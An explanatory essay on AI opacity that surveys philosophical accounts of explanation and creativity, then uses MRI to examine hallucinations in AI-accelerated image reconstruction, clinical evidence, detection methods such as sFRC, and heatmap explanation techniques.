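# Will AI become too complex for humans to understand how it produces its results? The case of MRI analysis

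## What does it mean to understand how an AI produced something?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) in use today runs on neural networks, which are long calculations that turn one set of numbers into another. The input may be the brightness of every point in a brain scan, and the output a probability for each of several diseases. Or the input may be a typed request and the output a poem, with numbers standing for the words. A training program, rather than a person, adjusts the numerical settings of these calculations over very many examples until the outputs are good often enough to be useful. The network with its finished settings is called the model.

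A model is opaque if someone with access to it can inspect every setting and the whole calculation and still be unable to explain why it gave one answer and not another.

People draw either a weaker or a stronger conclusion from this. The weaker one is that, for many AI outputs, nobody can currently give a full explanation of how the model arrived at them. The stronger one is that nobody will ever be able to, because models are or will become too complex for human minds. (The researchers Horvitz and West warned in 2026 about human understanding falling behind AI.) A survey of what current methods can do is enough to support the weaker conclusion. The stronger one needs an argument that also covers methods nobody has invented yet, and the failures of existing methods don't provide it. Both conclusions also depend heavily on what counts as an explanation, which is easiest to see in a very small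 network.

### A network with three weights

Suppose three neighbouring points in a grey picture have brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A network multiplies these values by settings called weights, which are −1, 2 and −1 respectively, and adds the results to get −0.2 + 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.3. The network outputs 1 if the sum is above 1 and 0 otherwise, so here it outputs 1.

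This design is a perceptron, which Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes as a simple ancestor of today's networks. The perceptron starts with arbitrary weights. Training runs it on an example whose correct answer is known, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights settle after enough examples.

With the weights −1, 2 and −1, a patch that is equally bright all over, with 0.9 at each point, gives a sum of −0.9 + 1.8 − 0.9 = 0, so the output is 0. A patch that is equally dark all over also gives 0. The network responds to a bright point between darker neighbours and ignores the overall brightness. This explanation does not appear in the list of weights. A person had to work it out by trying inputs and noticing a pattern, which takes a minute with three weights.

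A large model often has dozens of layers, each with thousands of such units, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A weight of 2 in the tenth layer means something like "double whatever unit 4,117 in the ninth layer produced". That only helps someone who knows what unit 4,117 responds to, and it may respond to a pattern that has no name. Creel grants that for smaller networks, a person with all the weights could trace every unit's response to a new image and so predict the classification. The person would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed.

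### Four things a person might understand

"How did it produce this?" can be a request for at least four different things.

- How engineers trained the model. For the small network this means the labelled examples and the rule for nudging the weights.
- Which inputs mattered. In the worked example the middle point added 1.8 to the sum and its neighbours took away 0.5, so the middle point drove the result.
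- What steps the model computed. The small network compares a point with its neighbours.
- Why the answer is correct. Suppose the output 1 stands for "small lesion". Whether a bright point really marks a lesion depends on the tissue and on the scanner, and no study of the weights will settle it.

People understand how an AI is trained much better than they understand the steps it takes to produce a result. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that their students understand such code when taught it. But the trained network has millions of weights, and neither the two researchers nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how it worked. So the claim that nobody can explain how an AI made something was mostly true of the steps, at least in 2019,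 but is false of the training.

Knowing why an answer is correct is different from knowing the steps that produced it. A reader who follows a mathematical proof line by line learns why the theorem is true, even without knowing how the proof was produced. Conversely, a researcher could in principle know every step by which a model arrived at "tumour" for a patient who has no tumour.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

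The usual definitions come from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which is about scientific simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether and why to accept the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. These definitions closely match the weak and strong forms of the claim. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* adds that opacity comes in degrees. This seems right, since someone who knows what half the units in a network do is better off than someone who doesn't know what any of them do.

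Both definitions also apply to people. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) notes that much human self-knowledge is opaque in this sense, since people can track the inputs and outputs of their own brain processes but have no access to what happens in between.

Whether a model is essentially opaque depends on which elements count as "relevant". Humphreys notes that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. If every multiplication counts, any large simulation is essentially opaque, because no human can check all its arithmetic, even when humans wrote and understand every equation in it. Essential opacity would then apply to climate models as well and would not be specific to AI. If the relevant elements are only those that a good explanation would mention, nobody yet knows whether a large model is essentially opaque.

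Humphreys blamed the speed and complexity of the computation. Creel replies that speed can't be the obstacle, because a computer can log its steps for a person to read afterwards. The trouble is the length of the log and the way the steps interact. She proposes asking about three kinds of transparency separately:

| Kind of transparency | What a person knows | A failure it would help to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
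| Functional | The general rule that takes inputs to outputs | A climate model whose patches and quick fixes have changed what it computes |
| Structural | How the code carries out that rule | Numerical errors in cosmology software, which came to light when scientists compared two packages |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, with this hardware and this data | Cosmic rays flipping bits in a balloon-borne telescope |

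A person can have any of these without the others. Engineers know the rule by which a deep neural network learns but not the rule it has learned, so Creel counts the network as functionally opaque. She also argues that partial transparency is worth having, because different people need it for different purposes. For example, an engineer looking for a hardware fault needs a record of the run but not a theory of the whole model.

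Some AI systems are opaque for reasons other than complexity. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: a company may keep its system secret, the person looking may lack the technical training to read it, or there may be a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and the scale at which people reason. Publication and teaching would address the first two, so only the mismatch supports the strong form of the claim. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the limits of the people looking. If so, better training would not remove it.

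### Does a trained network have a short description?

Lillicrap and Kording offer the most concrete reason to take the strong form seriously. They think people need a compact description of something to meaningfully understand it, and some things may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a compact way to value a position in Go, and centuries of instructional books have largely failed to supply one. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out a lot that would improve play.

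Object recognition looks more like Go. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote their paper, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed networks were no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the world is full of facts that no principle generates. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. A model that has learned thousands of categories from examples has to store something like these facts.

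They also give a demanding standard for success. Real understanding would let engineers write a powerful image recogniser in ordinary code, without training anything.

Physicists have found short descriptions of some systems that are too detailed to follow piece by piece. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a record of every molecule's movements in a glass of water would be a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Yet physicists have both concepts and can predict well with them. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be described as briefly, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable while each brain cell may be unique. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either, so the same doubt applies to AI.

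Still, the argument is weaker against explaining one output than against understanding a whole model. A telephone directory has no short description, but it isn't mysterious, because a reader can look up the one entry that matters. If a model's knowledge is a large collection of separate, simple facts, a researcher might find the few that affected a particular answer and ignore the rest. Experiments can test whether models are organised in a way that allows this. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that people may one day understand an ImageNet network, that someone may prove it impossible, or that only some superhuman intelligence will manage it.

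More recent work gives some encouragement. In *grokking*, a network in training that seemed only to have memorised its examples suddenly begins to handle new ones correctly. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network's internal complexity typically falls when this happens, as if a shorter rule had replaced the memorised cases. So better performance does not always mean a more complicated calculation. However, the best-known cases are small networks learning arithmetic, a subject where short rules exist. The paper also notes that researchers can measure, copy and alter everything inside a language model, which no one can do with a brain, but still have little agreement on a framework for describing what they find.

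### Creative outputs, and a test that builds in the answer

People most readily claim that AI is beyond explanation when a model makes something new. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the standard account of creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are novel and valuable, where "novel" can mean new to the person who has the idea or new in all of history. For a model, the nearest equivalent of "new to the person" is "not copied from the training examples", so a model's output is creative if it is new in this sense and people value it.

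Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style, as when a painter makes another impressionist painting. Transformational creativity changes a rule of the style. For example, chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. A process doesn't have to be inexplicable to be creative in any of these ways, and Boden aimed to show that creativity can be explained.

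A rival tradition treats inexplicability as the mark of creativity. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to *originate* anything". In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned her objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. A machine passes if it produces an output through a process it can repeat, not a hardware fluke, and its designer cannot explain how it did so. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) describes the last condition as requiring that neither the designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain the output by appealing to the machine's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

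If we define "creative" by this test, then "designers cannot explain their machines' creative outputs" is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and we learn nothing from it about any actual poem or picture. The definition also has the odd consequence that a poem would stop being creative, without a word of it changing, if a researcher worked out how a model had composed it.

Critics have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same test. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the objection that no machine could ever pass, since anyone able to build it could, with enough time, explain its output. On this view even a learning system fails, because its designer can work out what data it needed to produce the output. Those who think the designer can always explain the output and those who think the designer never can are talking about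 different things. The critics' explanation of a learning system concerns the data used to train it, while people who call today's models inexplicable usually mean that no one can explain the steps by which a model produces its output.

Bringsjord no longer seems to think inexplicability is enough. In an interview for *Thinking Machines?* (2020), from Mind Matters, a site whose publisher argues for human exceptionalism, he accepted that black-box models meet the condition about the designer. But he argued that they still do not pass, because playing Go and keeping a car in its lane are simple, well-defined tasks. He said that a good novel would impress him. This adds a requirement about the difficulty of the task that is not among the original three conditions.

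Surprise is also a poor guide to whether people understand how a machine produced something, because it depends on what they expected beforehand, and an explanation can come afterwards. Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950 by asking whether a machine can take people by surprise, and machines plainly can. Harold Cohen wrote the rules for AARON, a program that makes coloured drawings, and it still produced colour schemes he would not have dared to use. Boden quotes him as saying: "I am a first-class colorist. But AARON is a world-class colorist." In an essay for the magazine IAI, she writes that creativity is scientifically intelligible but not scientifically predictable. Nobody is surprised when a model labels a photograph of a cat "cat", yet Lillicrap and Kording said they could not describe the steps that lead to that kind of output.

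### Why MRI is a useful test

With medical scans, unlike poems, there is often a correct answer to compare an AI's output against. This makes it possible to check both the output and the explanations people offer for it.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes pictures of soft tissue without X-rays. A strong magnet lines up some of the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water and fat. Short radio pulses tip these nuclei out of line, and as they return they give off faint radio signals, which coils around the patient pick up. Additional magnetic fields that vary from place to place make the signal depend on where in the body it came from. Each measurement combines signals from a whole slice of the body and gives the strength of one pattern of stripes, coarse or fine, in the final image. Software adds these patterns together to make the picture, a step called reconstruction.

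The mathematics of reconstructing an image from a complete set of measurements is old and well understood. But a complete set takes time to collect, and patients have to lie still throughout, so engineers have trained models to produce images from fewer measurements, at the risk of adding detail that isn't real. Radiographers usually take several series of images, called sequences, with different pulse timings, because each sequence makes different tissues stand out.

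Other software then works on the finished pictures. It may outline a tumour or a type of tissue, estimate a number such as the patient's age from the look of the brain, or suggest a diagnosis. Developers used to build a separate model for each job. *Large-scale Multi-sequence Pretraining for Generalizable MRI Analysis in Versatile Clinical Applications* (2025) describes PRISM, a single model trained on more than 330,000 sequences. Its developers adapted it to outlining, classification and estimating quantities, and it showed some promise at writing reports.

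Prima, from the University of Michigan, suggests diagnoses from brain MRI and predicts how urgently the patient needs treatment. The university's announcement, *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI* (Fromson), gives its accuracy as up to 97.5%, which is its best result. EMJ's *AI Model Reads Brain MRI in Seconds* gives fuller figures. The developers trained Prima on more than 220,000 MRI studies (a study is all the images from one examination) and tested it over a year on nearly 29,500 more. Across 52 diagnoses, the average area under the curve was 92%. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has a condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing would get 50%. The developers measured these strong results by comparing Prima's outputs with the diagnoses, which didn't require knowing what Prima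 computes.

A newer Michigan model, Neuro-VL, takes in a whole MRI or CT (X-ray) study and answers questions about it in words. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) reports training the model on 392,236 MRI studies and 519,270 CT studies, about nine million scans in all. One network turns the scans into lists of numbers, a small connecting network condenses them, and Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model with roughly eight billion weights, writes the answer. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need more than two centuries to work out a single word of the answer by hand.

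## How much of an AI-made MRI picture is invented?

Models like Prima and Neuro-VL read pictures that reconstruction software has already made. When a neural network reconstructs a picture from incomplete measurements, it fills in the rest using patterns it learned from earlier scans. Most of what it fills in is right. Researchers call an error that looks real a hallucination, which can be a false detail added to the picture or a true detail missing from it.

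### Why scanners skip measurements

A scanner collects its measurements in rows, one after another, so skipping rows saves time. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) reports that faster scanning makes patients more comfortable, reduces their movement, shortens waiting lists and lowers the cost of each scan. Commercial AI products typically make scanning two to four times faster. A scanner that becomes four times faster only by skipping rows leaves out three-quarters of them. Other products let the scanner take noisier or coarser measurements and clean up the picture afterwards, so they also start with less information.

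The time saved in practice varies a lot. Siemens Healthineers advertises 70% faster brain scans on its *Deep Resolve* page. Haller et al. cite a study of 7,346 examinations on ten scanners, in which one tool cut scan time by up to 53% and another by up to 27%.

Engineers were already skipping rows before they used neural networks. In parallel imaging, several coils around the patient each pick up nearby tissue most strongly, and the differences between them make up for some of the missing rows. Compressed sensing looks for a picture that fits the measurements and has a compact mathematical description, as medical images do. So older software also combined the data with an assumption about what pictures look like. A neural network does the same with a much richer assumption learned from examples.

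Engineers train such a network by deleting most of the rows from complete scans and having it rebuild the full picture, with the picture from the complete scan as the correct answer. *AI in Musculoskeletal Imaging* (2026) describes two main designs. A post-processing network cleans up a picture that conventional software has already made, while a physics-driven network works on the raw measurements as part of the reconstruction.

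### Two pixels and one measurement

Reconstruction is an inverse problem, meaning that it works back from measurements to whatever caused them. The usual way to write it is

y = f(x) + e

where x is the true picture, f is what the scanner does to it, e is noise and y is the list of measurements. In MRI, f breaks the picture into patterns of stripes and keeps only the ones the scanner had time to measure. With rows missing, a huge number of pictures would give the same y. Most of them look nothing like a brain, so we can ignore them. The realistic pictures that fit the measurements, allowing for noise, are called the feasible set. Its diameter is the distance between the two pictures in it that differ most.

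Suppose a picture has only two pixels, the scanner measures only the sum of their brightness, which is 10, and every realistic picture has one bright pixel and one dark one with brightness 0. Then the true picture could be either (10, 0) or (0, 10). The distance between them is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, so any single answer is at least 7.1 away from one of them. A method that minimizes the largest possible error would output (5, 5), which is 7.1 from both but isn't a realistic picture. A method that outputs only realistic pictures must output one of the two, and its error is 14.1 if it outputs the wrong one.

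Now suppose a network learns from 100 earlier patients, 99 of whom had the bright pixel on the left. It will probably learn to answer (10, 0) every time. If future patients are similar, it will be right for 99 in 100 but wrong for every patient whose bright pixel is on the right. Someone who knew all the network's weights could explain exactly why it answers (10, 0), but they still couldn't tell which side a particular patient's bright pixel is on, because the sum doesn't contain that information.

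### When a false detail is unavoidable

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, prove general versions of this argument. They define a kind of hallucination called detail transfer. Take a true picture x and a detail x_det, which may add, remove or replace something. A reconstruction method hallucinates that detail, with size η, if two conditions hold:

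- The false picture, x + x_det, is itself realistic.
- When the method gets measurements of the true picture, its answers stay within η of the false picture and at least η away from the true one. This has to hold across a chosen set of possible noise, and for at least one noise value the answer has to be exactly the false picture.

In the two-pixel case, let the true picture be (0, 10) and the detail be (10, −10). Adding the detail to the true picture gives the false picture, (10, 0). The network that always outputs (10, 0) is at distance 0 from the false picture and 14.1 from the true one, so it hallucinates the detail.

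Most of the theorems concern consistent methods. A method is consistent if scanning its output picture would reproduce the actual measurements to within the noise. Such a method can only hallucinate details that barely change the scanner's measurements. If the noise is always smaller than ε, the noise-free measurements of the true and false pictures can differ by at most 2ε. For example, if noise can shift the two-pixel sum by anything less than 1, a reading of 10.75 fits both (10, 0) and (0, 11.5), but no reading fits both (10, 0) and (0, 15).

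The central theorem gives the exact condition for detail transfer when the detail is at least twice as large as η. A consistent method with realistic outputs will hallucinate a detail in a patient who lacks it if and only if the method is accurate enough on a patient who has the detail and whose measurements could be the same. So a network that reliably shows one patient's faint cyst will also show a cyst in a patient without one whenever noise makes their measurements identical. Researchers can check for this without knowing the patient's true anatomy, which they usually don't know.

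A consistent method with realistic outputs can't hallucinate a detail larger than the diameter of the feasible set. But if the diameter isn't zero, some false details are inevitable for two kinds of method that output realistic pictures: consistent methods that give a single answer, or a tight cluster of answers, for each set of measurements, and methods so stable that noise barely changes their output. For any size η up to half the diameter, at least one picture in the feasible set would lead such a method to a hallucination of that size. Engineers sometimes add noise during training to encourage stability, but according to Iagaru and colleagues, that does not protect against hallucinations.

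These results depend on the assumptions that the noise is additive and bounded and that the method's outputs are realistic. Nobody has a general way to verify that an output is realistic. In practice, researchers judge realism by similarity to a collection of example scans, so the diameters they compute are underestimates. They also have to measure distance in a way that doesn't hide a small lesion by averaging over the whole image. Iagaru and colleagues measure only a region of interest and let doctors decide what size of error matters.

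The theorems also do not establish how often hallucinations happen. They prove that some possible patient would get a false picture, but such patients might be one in ten or one in ten million.

### Could a real lesion disappear?

Iagaru and colleagues tested these ideas on brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection. They simulated an eightfold speed-up on more than 16,500 image slices and reconstructed them with a U-Net, a standard type of network for turning one image into another. They first searched for two real slices that the reduced measurements could not distinguish, and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, because different people's brains vary in so many ways that a match was unlikely. It matters more whether the measurements can distinguish a brain with a lesion from the same brain without it.

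To find out, the researchers made such pairs by taking a detail from one scan, subtracting the part that the reduced measurements would register, pasting the remainder into another scan and blending the edges. They added blood vessels, removed some, replaced a fluid-filled cavity called a ventricle, and added a cyst near the pineal gland. All four altered scans looked realistic, and their measurements were close to those of the originals. The U-Net's reconstructions did not show the pasted details, so the network would have erased the cyst if that scan had come from a real patient.

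The fifth attempt, with a larger abnormality labelled as a mass, went differently. The measurements captured a substantial part of the mass, and what remained after the subtraction looked quite unlike the original. A consistent method could not have invented that mass. So even at eightfold speed, the measurements can still show whether some abnormalities are there.

The researchers then generated 2,000 pairs of pictures by swapping ventricles and kept 1,686 after filtering. For each pair, they compared the U-Net's worst error with the theoretical minimum, which is half the distance between the two pictures. The errors rarely reached the minimum but were of the same order of magnitude.

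Eightfold acceleration is faster than hospitals usually scan, and these tests simulated a single receiver coil, while real scanners have many. The tests show that a scanner's measurements can fail to capture a clinically relevant detail, but not that this is common at ordinary speeds.

### What happens in hospitals

The most worrying clinical figures, quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, come from Hakim and colleagues' study of Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens product, in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. The study compared accelerated brain sequences reconstructed by the product with standard ones. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and at least as good as the standard in 95.7% of sequences. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, which are features that match nothing in the body, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The outlines of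 some important regions, including the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum, were also less clear in the accelerated pictures.

Iagaru and colleagues cite this study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. The 84.8% doesn't quite show that, because it is the share of sequences with any new artefact, even a faint band that no radiologist would mistake for disease. Some artefacts were more serious. In two patients, new bright areas in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for abnormal tissue, although the pictures were slightly better overall and less noisy than the standard ones. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions there.

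Other studies of accelerated scans are more encouraging. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025), four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients, without knowing which were conventional and which were accelerated with Deep Resolve. The study found that Deep Resolve halved scan time and preserved image quality. Conventional scans also have artefacts, because patients have more time to move. *Feasibility of deep learning-accelerated ultrafast T1-weighted VIBE Dixon imaging of the pelvis* (2026) found only slightly more artefacts in the accelerated pictures.

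Haller et al. conclude that hallucinations are "probably rare" at the speeds recommended for clinical use, but say that few scientists have investigated them. They point out that compressed sensing raised similar fears before it became standard. However, they collected little evidence about small abnormalities, which matter most. Of 93 published studies of commercial tools, only 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of such abnormalities, while 94% assessed how good the images looked. One study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases found a sensitivity of 92% with AI-accelerated scans, and lesions smaller than 4 mm were more likely to be missed.

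They also describe individual cases. In one patient, tiny probable metastases seemed to vanish on an AI-accelerated follow-up scan, then reappeared on the next standard scan. A doctor who saw only the first two scans might have thought the patient was improving. In another patient, an accelerated scan of the lower spine showed something that could have been a tumour, but a standard scan several days later was normal. The network may not have caused this, since shortening the scan can itself change how bright the spinal fluid looks.

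### Checking a picture patch by patch

Asking radiologists how good a picture looks is a poor way to find errors that look convincing. Common numerical scores average over the whole image, so a small false detail hardly affects them.

Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have developed a more local test. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, compare an AI-made picture with a trusted reference picture of the same patient, one small patch at a time. The name stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation. For each pair of patches, the software separates both into stripe patterns, groups the patterns by how fine they are, and calculates a correlation for each group:

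correlation = Σ(A · B*) / √(Σ|A|² · Σ|B|²)

Here A and B are complex numbers that give the strength and position of each pattern in the two patches, and B* is the complex conjugate of B. A value of 1 means the patterns match, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

Coarse patterns nearly always match, because even a bad reconstruction gets the blurry outline right. The finest patterns hardly ever match, because they are mostly noise. Hallucinations tend to show up in between, so the software finds the level of fineness at which the correlation drops below a set value, and flags the patch if that level is too coarse. In the MRI test, the patches were 48 pixels square and the set value was 0.75. The cut-off for flagging a patch was about a third of the way to the finest pattern the image could hold, roughly matching the third of the measurements that the researchers had kept. They chose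 these settings on a separate image, using a map of its hallucinations from an earlier mathematical method.

They then applied the test to brain scans of four children, with these results:

| Reconstruction method | Share of measurements used | Patches flagged, out of 196 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard formula | All | 2 (1%) |
| Standard formula | Half | 22 (11%) |
| Standard formula | A third | 60 (31%) |
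| U-Net | A third | 43 (22%) |
| Total variation | A third | 42 (21%) |

The U-Net did better than the standard formula when both had the same data, but much worse than the formula did with all or even half of the measurements. A medical officer helped to review the flagged patches, and nearly all contained errors, such as thickened grey matter or a missing fold. This doesn't mean that a fifth of a typical AI-made MRI picture is false. Not every flagged error would matter to a doctor, the test missed some errors, and the U-Net had trained on adults, so children's brains were harder for it.

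Kc and colleagues also compared two networks that sharpen CT images. The newer one scored better on the usual quality measures, but sFRC flagged more of its patches (901 of 12,032 on the harder set of images, against 787 for the older network). Some of the extra flags may be false alarms.

The main limitation of sFRC is that it needs the reference picture. A developer can make one by scanning volunteers slowly, so the test is useful before a product goes on sale. A hospital that has just done a fast scan doesn't have a reference picture, and if it did, it wouldn't need the AI picture.

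Some hallucinations occur because the network is sensitive to tiny changes in its input. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) made networks draw a line that wasn't there by adding changes too small to see to the raw measurements. Standard quality scores could not reliably detect the false line. Haller et al. consider such carefully designed noise extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

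### How much the safeguards help

One safeguard is to build the physics of the scanner into the reconstruction, so that the picture has to agree with the measurements. This should prevent errors like the invented mass, because a real mass would have left a trace in the data. It may also make networks steadier: Buğday and colleagues found that VarNet, a physics-driven network, was disturbed much less than a U-Net on brain scans. But checking a picture against the measurements can't catch a false detail that would leave no trace in them. Kc and colleagues tested a physics-constrained CT method that combined AI with the scanner's geometry, and still found false dark bands and distortions of the bowel when they looked at finer detail.

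Extra scan types help more because they add information. If a second measurement of the two-pixel picture gives twice the left pixel plus the right one, the result is 20 for (10, 0) and 10 for (0, 10), which distinguishes the two. In the same way, other sequences ruled out the false lesions in the Deep Resolve Boost study. Haller et al. expect radiologists to be suspicious of anything that appears in only one slice or one type of image. This check works better for invented lesions than for erased ones, because nothing in the picture prompts anyone to look for an erased lesion. It also works less well if every sequence is heavily accelerated.

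A third approach is to generate many pictures from the same measurements, often with a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Details that change from one picture to the next are doubtful. In the two-pixel case, a good sampler would produce (10, 0) about 99 times in 100 and (0, 10) about once. The theorem about tightly clustered answers doesn't apply here, but only because the method doesn't settle on one answer. The method also depends on how well the model has learned what is realistic. If the model has never learned that a rare lesion is possible, all its samples will leave the lesion out, and Iagaru and colleagues warn that hallucinations can then look like high-confidence features.

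The most reliable remedy is to collect more measurements during the scan. Haller et al. show reconstructions in which abnormalities become less evident as the speed-up increases but are mostly lost only above about 24-fold, far beyond the speed-ups used in clinical products.

### Would understanding the network help?

Understanding the network would help with some errors. Sensitivity to tiny changes and poor performance on children after training on adults are both faults in a particular network, and someone who understood that network might find and fix the cause.

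Understanding the network might also show that a detail came from the training examples and not from the patient. But Iagaru and colleagues' pasting method can often give a similar warning without anyone looking at the weights. A radiologist picks a suspicious detail, and the software removes as much of it as it can without contradicting the measurements. If the detail is gone and the altered picture still looks real, the radiologist can't tell from the measurements whether the detail exists. The method requires the scanner process f to be known and linear, meaning that the measurements of two pictures added together are the sum of their separate measurements.

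The unavoidable hallucinations come from missing information, not from the complexity of the model. The theorem about them applies to hand-written formulas as well as to neural networks, and two experiments support this explanation. In one, Iagaru and colleagues trained the same network design three times to sharpen shrunken images of handwritten digits, with a different amount of noise each time. Without noise, no two digits in the collection produced exactly the same small image, and the network made no hallucinations on the first 100 test images. It also handled the digits 1, 3 and 4, which were not in its training data. With noise, the network hallucinated, and more noise made the hallucinations more frequent and more severe, even though the network was no more complex than before.

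The other experiment, by Kc and colleagues, tested total variation and a U-Net on scans of children's brains. Total variation is a classical method with no neural network. Its one-line rule, written by people, favours pictures made of smooth areas with sharp edges. Total variation had 42 flagged patches and the U-Net had 43. Four scans are too few to show that the two methods are equally good, but total variation clearly produced false details even though it is easy to understand.

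The rule "always put the bright pixel on the left" is very easy to understand, but it is wrong for the same rare patient as the network is. So even a complete explanation of the network's weights would not help that patient, though a second measurement would.

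## Do heatmaps show what an MRI model relied on?

Researchers usually make a heatmap to find out which parts of a finished scan led a model to its diagnosis or other output. The heatmap colours each part of the scan by its supposed importance to that output. It is a post hoc explanation because a separate method produces it after the model has been trained.

A heatmap is faithful if it shows what the model relied on, and plausible if it looks sensible to an expert. Suppose a dementia model relies on the outline of the head and doesn't use the hippocampus, a memory region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. A neurologist would find a heatmap that marks the hippocampus plausible, even though it would be wrong about the model. A faithful heatmap would mark the outline of the head, which would look like a mistake but would reveal a serious fault in the model.

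### Four ways to make a heatmap

Let S be the model's score for some answer, such as "dementia", and let x_j be the brightness of voxel j (a voxel is a pixel in a three-dimensional scan). The simplest heatmap is the plain gradient:

heat_j = |∂S/∂x_j|

The heat of voxel j is how quickly the score changes when only that voxel gets slightly brighter. For the three-weight network described earlier, the score before the cut-off is −x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃, so the heats are 1, 2 and 1 for every picture. In a deep network, the heats differ from picture to picture.

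*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of the plain gradient. Similar voxels can have very different gradients, so the map is noisy. The gradient can also be near zero at something the model relies on, because the score has levelled off. If a lesion raises the score until its brightness reaches 0.5 and has no further effect above that, a lesion with brightness 0.9 gets no heat.

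SmoothGrad tackles the noise. It makes n copies of the scan, adds different random noise ε_k to each one, and averages the gradients:

heat_j = (1/n) Σ_k ∂S(x + ε_k)/∂x_j

Suppose the gradients in four noisy copies are 4, −3, 5 and −5 at one voxel and 2, 1, 2 and 2 at another. The first copy alone would rank the first voxel higher. The averages are 0.25 and 1.75, so the first voxel ranks lower after averaging because its positive and negative gradients mostly cancel out.

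GradCAM looks at a late layer of the network instead of the scan itself. Such a layer holds many small grids of numbers called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurred. If A^k_i is the value of map k at position i, and each map has Z positions, GradCAM calculates

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_i ∂S/∂A^k_i

heat_i = max(0, Σ_k w_k A^k_i)

The first line gives each map a weight, which is the average effect of its values on the score. The second line adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. For example, suppose one map contains 0, 3, 0 and 0 with weight 0.5, and another contains 1, 1, 1 and 1 with weight −0.2. The totals are −0.2, 1.3, −0.2 and −0.2, so only the second position is highlighted. Software then stretches this small grid over the whole image. A standard 50-layer network reduces a photograph 224 pixels wide to a 7 × 7 grid by the last layer,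 so the heatmap is blurry.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to share out. Starting at the output, each unit passes its share back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj) R_j

Here R is a unit's share, a_i is the output of unit i, and w_ij is the weight on its connection to unit j in the next layer. In the three-weight network the points contributed −0.2, 1.8 and −0.3 to a score of 1.3, so those numbers are also their shares. This basic rule gives the same result as Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient.

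In practice, researchers use modified rules that produce cleaner pictures. One counts only positive contributions. It would give the middle point the whole 1.3 and its neighbours nothing, even though the network would not have responded if the neighbours had been as bright as the middle.

### Why looking at a heatmap isn't enough

Researchers have often judged heatmaps by eye. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a scoping review of 32 studies, found that only four studies measured the quality of the explanations with numbers. Most of the rest relied on visual inspection or comparison with anatomy.

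Comparing a heatmap with anatomy tests whether the heatmap is plausible. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025) compared heatmaps from brain-age models, which estimate a person's age from a scan, with known signs of ageing. The strongest correlation, 0.69, was with the volume of the ventricles. Such comparisons help connect a heatmap to biology, because a heatmap marks a place but not which property of that place mattered. However, a method that highlighted the ventricles in every scan, whatever the model did, might also score well. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (Singh, Brima and Levin, 2025) used anatomical measurements as a stand-in for the correct explanation and asked six clinicians for their opinions. Neither anatomical comparisons nor clinicians' opinions can show whether the model used the marked region.

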